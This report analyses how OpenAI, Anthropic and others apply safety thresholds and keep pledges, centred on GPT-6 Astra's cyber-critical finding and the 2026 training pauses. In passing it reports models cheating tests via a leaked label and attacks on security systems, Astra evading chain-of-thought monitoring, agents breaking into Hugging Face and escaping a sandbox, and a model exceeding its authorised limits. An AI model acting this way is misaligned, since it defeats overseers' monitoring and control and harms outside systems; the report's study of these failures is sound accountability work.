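| Define the dangerous capability | Safety Advisory Group approves the account of how harm could happen | Which harms are severe enough to track |
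| Test the model | Staff run automated tests; the advisory group can ask for deeper study | Which tests to run, and how hard to push the model |
| Compare the result with the threshold | Safety Advisory Group | How to weigh scores against other evidence |
| Apply safeguards | Safety Advisory Group judges whether they are enough | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Decide on release | Chief executive or a delegate | Whether to take the group's advice |
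| Publish | OpenAI | What to summarise or redact |

The Safety Advisory Group is a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, receives its advice and makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation. A committee of the board can demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but nobody below it can stop a release the chief executive wants.

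Companies use discretion even before anyone runs a test, when they choose which risks their frameworks cover. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI deals with persuasion through its usage rules instead, so no score on a persuasion test can trigger a safeguard under the framework.

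Comparing a score with a threshold also requires judgment. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a given level, and the advisory group weighs them with everything else it knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, shows how provisional these thresholds can be. Astra scored 0.528 on one test related to biological design, against an indicative threshold of 0.600, and 0.40 on another, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose the second threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called setting that threshold difficult and expected to change its methods and thresholds as it learned more.

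OpenAI also retired two older biological tests. It had good reason to drop one of them, because early versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from a label left in the test environment. Astra scored below the threshold on both the old and new tests, so the switch did not affect the outcome. But OpenAI chooses the test, sets the pass mark and decides when to retire the test, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a replacement is better or just more convenient for the company.

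A score below the threshold is weak reassurance. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better tools or prompts. On the first of those biological tests, an improvement of about 14% would put Astra past the indicative threshold.

The choice of safeguards leaves the most room for judgment. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets no numerical standard for this and describes its lists of safeguards as examples. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from 2025, found the directions for preventing misuse sensible but "very unclear" on what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but only if it announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

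### How the levels compare

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all match safeguards to capabilities, but they divide up the dangers differently and attach different consequences.

| Company | Dangers that have a threshold | What crossing one leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons; new ones; sabotage; automated research | Its own plan for each danger, plus a stricter recommendation to the whole industry |
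| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks, and for AI research | Security and deployment safeguards matched to the level |

None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. A model that was exceptionally good at hacking but nothing else would trigger formal duties at OpenAI, while Anthropic would have to catch it through its general risk reports or another threshold, such as the one for sabotage. Anthropic might still act on the danger, but outsiders would have no specific commitment to hold it to.

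The levels also apply at different times. OpenAI's High level mainly governs release, while Critical also applies during training, when no customer has seen the model and outsiders have little chance of noticing a breach. In the inequality from the first section, *p* is therefore low where the requirement is most burdensome.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It applied that rating as a precaution. The High threshold covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable security flaws.

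A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. According to the 2025 commentary, this threshold sounded extremely high. Less than seventeen months after publishing the threshold, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached it.

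#### What OpenAI did

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

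On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and many other workloads were still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm; otherwise, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. A company that only wanted a policy to show outsiders would have little reason to keep using so much extra computing.

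The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI declared the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September but held back the strongest cyber functions. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. Approved users were to get more access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

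#### What the framework required

| Commitment in the April 2025 framework | What OpenAI reported | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Start on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold | Stricter controls from 7 August, 25 days before the formal finding | Yes |
| At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified Critical-level standards | Paused work that fell short of the new controls; other work continued | Disputable |
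| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk during development | Isolation, encryption, monitoring, alignment tests before internal use | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgment |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | Still rewriting it on 18 August | No |
| Publish test results, safeguards and the reasons for release | System card on 3 September | Yes |

The halt is the hardest of these to judge. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had written down what Critical-level protection means. The framework has detailed appendices for High and nothing equivalent for Critical, which suggests that OpenAI expected to write the missing part first. On a looser reading, the controls OpenAI announced in August were the missing standard, and any work that met them could go ahead. OpenAI acted on something like the looser reading. The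 framework partly supports that reading, because it commits OpenAI only to specifying a standard and doesn't say how formally or where. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 summary, also describes the duty more mildly, as having adequate safeguards during development.

The timing of the formal finding made the question easier to avoid. From 7 August to 1 September, Astra was only possibly Critical, and OpenAI declared it Critical on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards, the situation in which the halt would most clearly have applied. This may not have been deliberate, since the expert tests took time and OpenAI imposed many of the precautions without waiting for them. But a company that wanted to avoid a halt could postpone the finding until its safeguards were ready.

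OpenAI could have denied that Astra was Critical. The first condition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the examples in OpenAI's announcement come mainly from browsers and one operating system. A less cautious company could have spent months disputing whether those count as "many".

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework in mid-August, and when OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had written only that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework in time.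 However, it released a Critical model under a text that it had described as unfinished for that purpose.

It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI does not mention the Safety Advisory Group in any of its four posts on Astra's cyber risk between 7 August and 3 September, and it does not name the person who approved the release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, but the 2025 framework had made the group responsible for reviewing every release in scope.

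#### Whether the safeguards worked

In OpenAI's tests before release, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

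OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, but this safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI did not treat this as a bar to release, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The framework does not specify how much monitoring a Critical model can evade before the safeguards become insufficient.

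Outside evidence is limited and less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

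### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic reached its first major threshold in May 2025, more than a year before Astra, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. It designed these for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer clearly rule it out, and that its policy required it to take the safer course. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex and then for Astra in August.

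Anthropic added classifiers to prevent misuse. These are separate models that screen conversations and block help with such weapons. It also tightened security to prevent theft of the model's weights, partly by limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that held them.

This is probably the clearest case of a threshold changing what a developer did. Anthropic had described the safeguards in advance, the test results triggered them, and no public incident or government order is an obvious alternative explanation. The classifiers also have drawbacks, because they need computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

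However, about a week before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic met a standard that it had just made easier. Insiders are among the hardest attackers to stop, and the company may have discovered while preparing for ASL-3 that it could not claim to stop them. If so, changing the text was more honest than claiming to comply with the old version. But outsiders who had relied on that version got less protection than it described, the first time that protection would have mattered. The approaching threshold seems to have led Anthropic both to improve its security and to lower its requirement.

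Anthropic's 2026 policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If a model crosses the upper one, which covers new weapons, Anthropic plans only to extend its existing protections and advise policymakers. OpenAI's Critical level for biology describes a similar danger but calls for a halt until the company has specified new standards. Whether a system card reports that a model has crossed the upper threshold therefore matters less at Anthropic than it would at OpenAI. This reduces the temptation to bias the result, but it also makes the threshold less useful as a constraint.

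### What caused the pauses and restrictions of 2026

If thresholds change practice, they should explain at least some of the times developers slowed down. The main slowdowns in 2026 had several different causes.

| When | What happened | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Incident |
| By mid-August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Mainly an incident; OpenAI also cited the threshold |
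| From 7 August | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet new controls | Threshold |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest training run | Both |
| September | OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions | Threshold |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test outside the formal tiers |
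| 2026 | Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | Government order |
| November | Anthropic delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks | Company's own judgment |

The first incident happened in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The second began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the resulting halt lasted 11 days.

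#### Incident or threshold?

OpenAI has given slightly different explanations for the two-week pause. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face breach and the possibility that Astra was Critical. On 1 September it said it had paused after the breach to harden its training systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also linked the pause to a model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

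The dates make the incident a likelier cause of the pause than the threshold. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Early test results may already have worried staff, so the threshold could have played some part, but the incident alone seems enough to explain the pause.

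The threshold is a more likely cause of what OpenAI did next. On 7 August the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluations. It attributes the change to the finding about Astra. It also cited the model's cyber risk as its reason for limiting the strongest functions at launch. The breach probably had some influence here too, since OpenAI had spent the previous weeks learning what a capable hacking model could do to someone else's systems.

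Thresholds contributed to four of the nine events in the table, and incidents also contributed to four. These counts are weak evidence, because seven of the nine events come from one company and someone else might separate OpenAI's August events differently. The scope of each response is more informative. When a threshold was the only trigger, OpenAI stopped work that fell short of its new controls and limited what customers could do with one model. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluation across its most capable models.

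That difference may exist because a threshold gives a company time to prepare, so it can apply safeguards selectively and keep working. An incident shows that existing safeguards have already failed, and until staff know why, they can't be sure which activities are safe. Even a framework that worked perfectly might cause very few major pauses, so the smaller scale of the threshold responses is not evidence that thresholds are useless. The incidents do show that OpenAI's preparations were inadequate.

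#### The model that failed a different kind of test

GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit neatly into either group. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to shelve it to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are based on what a model is able to do, so a tendency to exceed those limits does not put a model over either threshold.

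The framework was still relevant. Once a model reaches the High or Critical capability threshold, OpenAI has to show that it has adequate safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It can do this partly with evidence that the model reliably follows instructions, and that evidence is weaker if the model oversteps its authority. A behavioural failure can therefore matter under the framework once a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI has said only that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which does not establish whether it made that decision under the framework.

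Thresholds played a smaller part in two other events in the table. Claude Fable 5 was suspended because of a government order, so the case provides little evidence about voluntary standards. Anthropic's November delay, described in the previous section, was the company's own choice.

#### Did the frameworks make the pauses possible?

Defenders of safety frameworks can accept all of this and still argue that the frameworks mattered. They can say that an incident may have prompted a pause, but the company could respond quickly because it already had people who tested for dangerous capabilities, terms for describing them, and a procedure for reporting bad news to the chief executive. Without these, a developer might have treated the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary security problem, fixed the vulnerability and carried on training.

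The August announcement supports this reading. OpenAI concluded one night that Astra might be Critical and told the public the next day. It could do so only because it had already defined Critical and was testing for it. OpenAI also pointed to its use of the same framework in June 2025 to prepare safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. It had identified the relevant danger in the 2025 framework, where it warned that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk.

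OpenAI had identified the danger but did not guard against it well enough. It had been treating models as High in cyber since February, and the breach still happened in July. Before the breach, it monitored the activities it considered riskiest, internal deployments and its main training runs, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The agents escaped during an evaluation, the stage when a company is supposed to find out whether a model is dangerous.

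Many of the procedures that made stopping easier also came after the incidents. They include a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and a rule that frontier training should have no live internet access. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This suggests that the company's failures shaped its safeguards at least as much as its advance preparation did. It was also under outside pressure, and California has since sued it over the incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

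Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the breach. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI was dispersing the people who were supposed to be the framework's main contribution just before it needed them. The argument from preparation is stronger if OpenAI is right, though it would still help to know whether anyone on that team had asked for wider monitoring before July, and what the chief executive decided.

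## Whether companies keep their pledges to governments

A company can change its own safety framework, but if it makes a pledge to a government, the government can at least ask whether the company has kept it. Most leading developers have made such a pledge since 2023, but outsiders have closely checked few of these pledges.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well their own publications showed that they had kept the commitments. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

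The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a passage of the original text. A company earned a point if the documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the passage described. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each company could affect its score by choosing what to publish.

| Commitment | What companies promised, in brief | Indicators | Average score |
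|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models to find dangerous weaknesses, with outside help | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Restrict access to the weights and watch for insider threats | 3 | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
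| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations and test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, privacy and child protection | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support research on problems like climate change, and public education | 3 | 35% |

The high watermarking score is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of companies that had no models producing audio or images. Without the watermarking commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%. The companies that did have such models still averaged 84% on watermarking, so most of them did well on this commitment.

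Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each. The paper lists Palantir among the eleven in its text but gives it full marks in its results tables. Counting Palantir as zero gives the 17% average and counting it as 100% gives 23%, but weight security is the weakest commitment either way.

Companies seem to have been most reliable at keeping promises that also helped them sell something. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

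#### One indicator from pledge to score

One weight-security indicator concerns insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model. The companies had promised a "robust insider threat detection program" consistent with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. Based on this pledge, Wang and colleagues check whether a company runs such a programme for its models or AI services.

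Two researchers searched each company's documents, using an AI search tool to help find more, and scored the company independently. Each had to record a source and a quotation. Anthropic earned the point for having an insider risk programme because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. Amazon scored zero because the researchers found no evidence of a programme covering its Nova models. Salesforce also scored zero. It offers insider threat detection as a service, but nothing clearly indicated that it used the service to protect its own AI systems.

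Each point counts for a third of a company's weight-security score and about 3.3 percentage points of its total. Anthropic earned its point by describing a programme, and nobody tested whether the programme could detect theft. The scoring criterion also omits the word "robust", so a minimal programme and an excellent one would earn the same point. The score would probably not reflect a change such as Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025.

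The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people who each say yes about half the time would agree on about half the scores by chance, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. On the agreement scale used for Zhu's study, it is roughly 0.5. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled the final scores. Another team might well score individual companies differently, but a gap as large as the one between OpenAI and Apple would probably remain.

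#### Why the first signatories scored higher

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect.

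Inflection's score supports that explanation. The company signed in July but scored only 37%, below the average for September signatories. The other six July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and averaged 74%. Inflection is only one case, but the kind of company seems to matter more than when it signed. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because companies could earn up to two information-sharing points through forum membership.

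Some low scorers may also have promised very little. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best. On a strict reading, a company that never built such a model had almost nothing to do. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship product anyway, even when the company largely did not develop models. They recommend tailoring future pledges to each company's role, which would make low scores easier to interpret.

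#### What the scores leave open

A company that scored zero may have done nothing, or it may have acted without publishing evidence. Apart from the public reporting commitment, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and describing security measures in detail can help attackers. The eight companies that scored zero on third-party reporting have a much weaker excuse for publishing nothing, because a reward for finding flaws works only if outsiders know about it.

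The researchers did not give companies a baseline score for their conduct before signing, and they awarded some points for things companies had already done. Scale AI and Stability AI, which signed in September 2023, each earned the external red-teaming point by taking part in a public challenge held that August. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on a source from 2019.

The researchers also did not score companies that had not signed, such as xAI and Mistral. Without these comparisons, their 52% shows how far signatories kept their pledges, but not how much of their good conduct the White House caused.

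Companies' own accounts are not good evidence of whether they kept their pledges. Meta claimed to have kept its information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues read the commitment as covering information that was not already public. Anthropic was more helpful and published a page that matched each of its commitments to the actions it had taken. The researchers propose that all signatories publish such a report six months after signing and explain what they would have done without the pledge. Companies would have a reason to flatter themselves, but outsiders could check a company's specific claims against what it did earlier.

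### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had signed the White House pledges or would soon be working under them. The others included xAI, Mistral, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies joined later.

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

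Publication is the easiest of these promises to check, because it has a deadline and produces a public document. It is also the best candidate for something that companies did because of a pledge. This is when the original signatories first published:

| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Between Seoul and the end of 2024 | Naver |
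| February 2025, the month of the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| No framework among the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the 16 had therefore published a framework by the deadline. Two of the companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia, also published, making 12 of 20 in total. The companies in the bottom row may have published something since.

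Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their frameworks before the pledge, so it cannot explain why they had them. Six of the other seven companies published theirs in the month of the deadline, which would be very unlikely if the deadline had no influence. The approaching European rules for general-purpose models gave companies another reason to write a framework, but they do not explain why so many frameworks appeared just as the Paris summit was due to begin. The companies could also see one another publishing, and none would have wanted to arrive in Paris without a framework.

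The pledge very probably affected when these companies published their frameworks. Its effect on whether they published is less certain, because some might have written one anyway later in 2025. Still, the pledge seems to have helped spread the practice from three leading developers to other companies, including some with much smaller safety teams.

A deadline can also encourage companies to publish before they are ready. xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft, promised a revised version within three months and published it in August, about three months later than promised. Companies could also meet the deadline with a weak framework, and most of the frameworks scored poorly in Stelling and colleagues' grading. The Seoul text contains no formal penalty for missing the deadline altogether.

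There is much less evidence about the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model. Anthropic and Meta both signed it, but Anthropic later weakened the pledge to pause in its own framework, and Meta weakened its framework's ban on releasing high-risk models. Neither change necessarily breaks the Seoul promise, because each company sets its own thresholds. Meta could argue that a model whose risk it has reduced to moderate is below its threshold.

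For the same reason, outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had broken the promise. They would have to show that a risk exceeded the company's own threshold, that its safeguards could not bring the risk down, and that it went ahead anyway. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the closest example so far of a company keeping the promise. But OpenAI said that it needed more time to meet its safety standards, not that it could not make the model safe enough.

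### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Of the six, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. The scores of the other five (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia) on those commitments ranged from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI.

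As Infosecurity Magazine describes them, the Accord has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
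4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangements and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

#### How firmly the companies committed themselves

In the Accord's main clause, the signatories write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies argues that government lawyers would remove "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a statement. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly and establish standards.

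That criticism is a little too harsh. In a closing passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. In Zhu's ranking of verbs, a commitment belongs in the strongest group, so a signatory that never hired an outside evaluator would struggle to claim it had promised nothing.

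The Accord is much weaker on what counts as keeping the promise. It sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, it states no consequences for ignoring it.

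#### The December milestones

On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and the White House announced a timetable. CNA (2026) quotes the main terms:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Evidence that the team has any authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | An audit |
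| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The controls themselves |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | A standard shared by all six companies |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | A firm promise to hold the meeting |

The timetable improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no system for monitoring whether companies carried them out. Officials added dates nine weeks after the signing, and each date is for something a company either has or has not done. But a company could meet every deadline without completing an audit or changing a decision about a model, and the review of compliance has the weakest wording in the table.

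The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. In the December statement, the auditor monitors the safety of the models. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the auditor as verifying that safety. Checking that controls work takes far less access and expertise than establishing that a model is safe. The companies' contracts with their auditors will matter more than any of these descriptions.

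On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027, the day after the last milestone. The force could use the report to tell the public which companies had met their deadlines, though its announced task does not require this.

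#### What supporters and critics make of it

Supporters mostly defend the Accord as a beginning. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling reporters that "this is a start". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that developers were "moving together as one". If Huang is right, that could matter a great deal, but the companies need to see one another complying, and the December milestones give them little evidence of that.

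Critics reply that the government has tried voluntary pledges before. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that after the summer's incidents, the companies' early-warning systems had clearly failed by the companies' own accounting. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told him that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges alone would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump later overrode that order. Sanger also writes that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in model development, which would go further than hiring an auditor, but the published terms of the Accord mention only an external auditor or evaluator.

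Other critics want to change who receives the findings or who pays for the damage. The News International reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, called for regulation and "robust legal liability". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that existing laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after harm has occurred.

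AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes the most damaging claim, that every signatory already operated all four layers when it signed. If so, the Accord changed nothing, and the companies gained a chance to shape future rules around their existing practices, which smaller competitors would then have to pay to match. The claim has some support, since OpenAI already had a board committee that could demand safety reports, and Anthropic's policy already required an outside review about once a year. But the companies agreed in December to form internal teams and hire auditors, which suggests that at least some of them did not yet have what the Accord describes.

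Researchers can still compare companies' practices before and after the Accord if someone records which layers each company had before 29 September. xAI may be the most informative case because it probably has more room to change than OpenAI or Anthropic. It made no pledge in 2023 and has revised its safety framework four times without publishing an explanation. If xAI hires its first outside auditor in December, the Accord will be a plausible reason.

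### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the Accord, treated the effectiveness of companies' safety frameworks as uncertain because of the lack of evidence already described. Wang and colleagues' scores provide some of that evidence, but they are based only on public documents from before 2025. Nobody has measured how much any of these three pledges reduced risk. A company could have earned all 30 points and published a framework in time for the Paris summit, but still missed the misconfigured test environment through which its agents later escaped.

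## How reporting and disclosure work

Wang and colleagues could credit each company only for what it had published. Disclosure makes that kind of checking possible, and supporters of reporting schemes often also hope that a company that has to describe its safety work in public will do more of it.

### From a report to a change in conduct

For outsiders to influence a company through its reports, several things have to go right. Suppose a developer agrees to report how it tested a model for hacking ability:

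| Step | In the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company collects the information | Staff find out which tests the team ran | Nobody kept records, or the answer is costly to find |
| The company publishes it | It describes the tests and results at launch | It omits bad results, or publishes after customers have the model |
| Outsiders compare companies | Researchers notice that a rival tested more thoroughly | Each company describes something different, or nobody can check what it wrote |
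| Someone who matters reacts | A large customer threatens to buy from the rival | The people who read the report have no influence |

In the inequality from the first section, publishing a report raises *p*, the chance that somebody notices a breach, only if an honest report would reveal the breach and outsiders can tell whether the report is honest. Publishing raises *L*, the company's loss, only if some reader can penalize the company.

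Preparing a report can also change what a developer does before anyone outside reads it. While collecting the information, staff may discover that nobody ran an important test, and then run it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability from political theory that helps explain why publishing is often not enough. Under this definition, outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, some body must be able to demand that it justify its conduct, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability because the regulator reviews evidence before sale and can order recalls. The voluntary schemes for AI developers mostly provide information and leave others to decide how to use it.

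### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest series of data on disclosure by AI companies. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that make foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products can build on, three times, each time on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest | Lowest |
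|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (one joint entry), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |

In the newest edition, 34 indicators cover what went into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people get and use it. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 89% of the scores before they discussed the rest.

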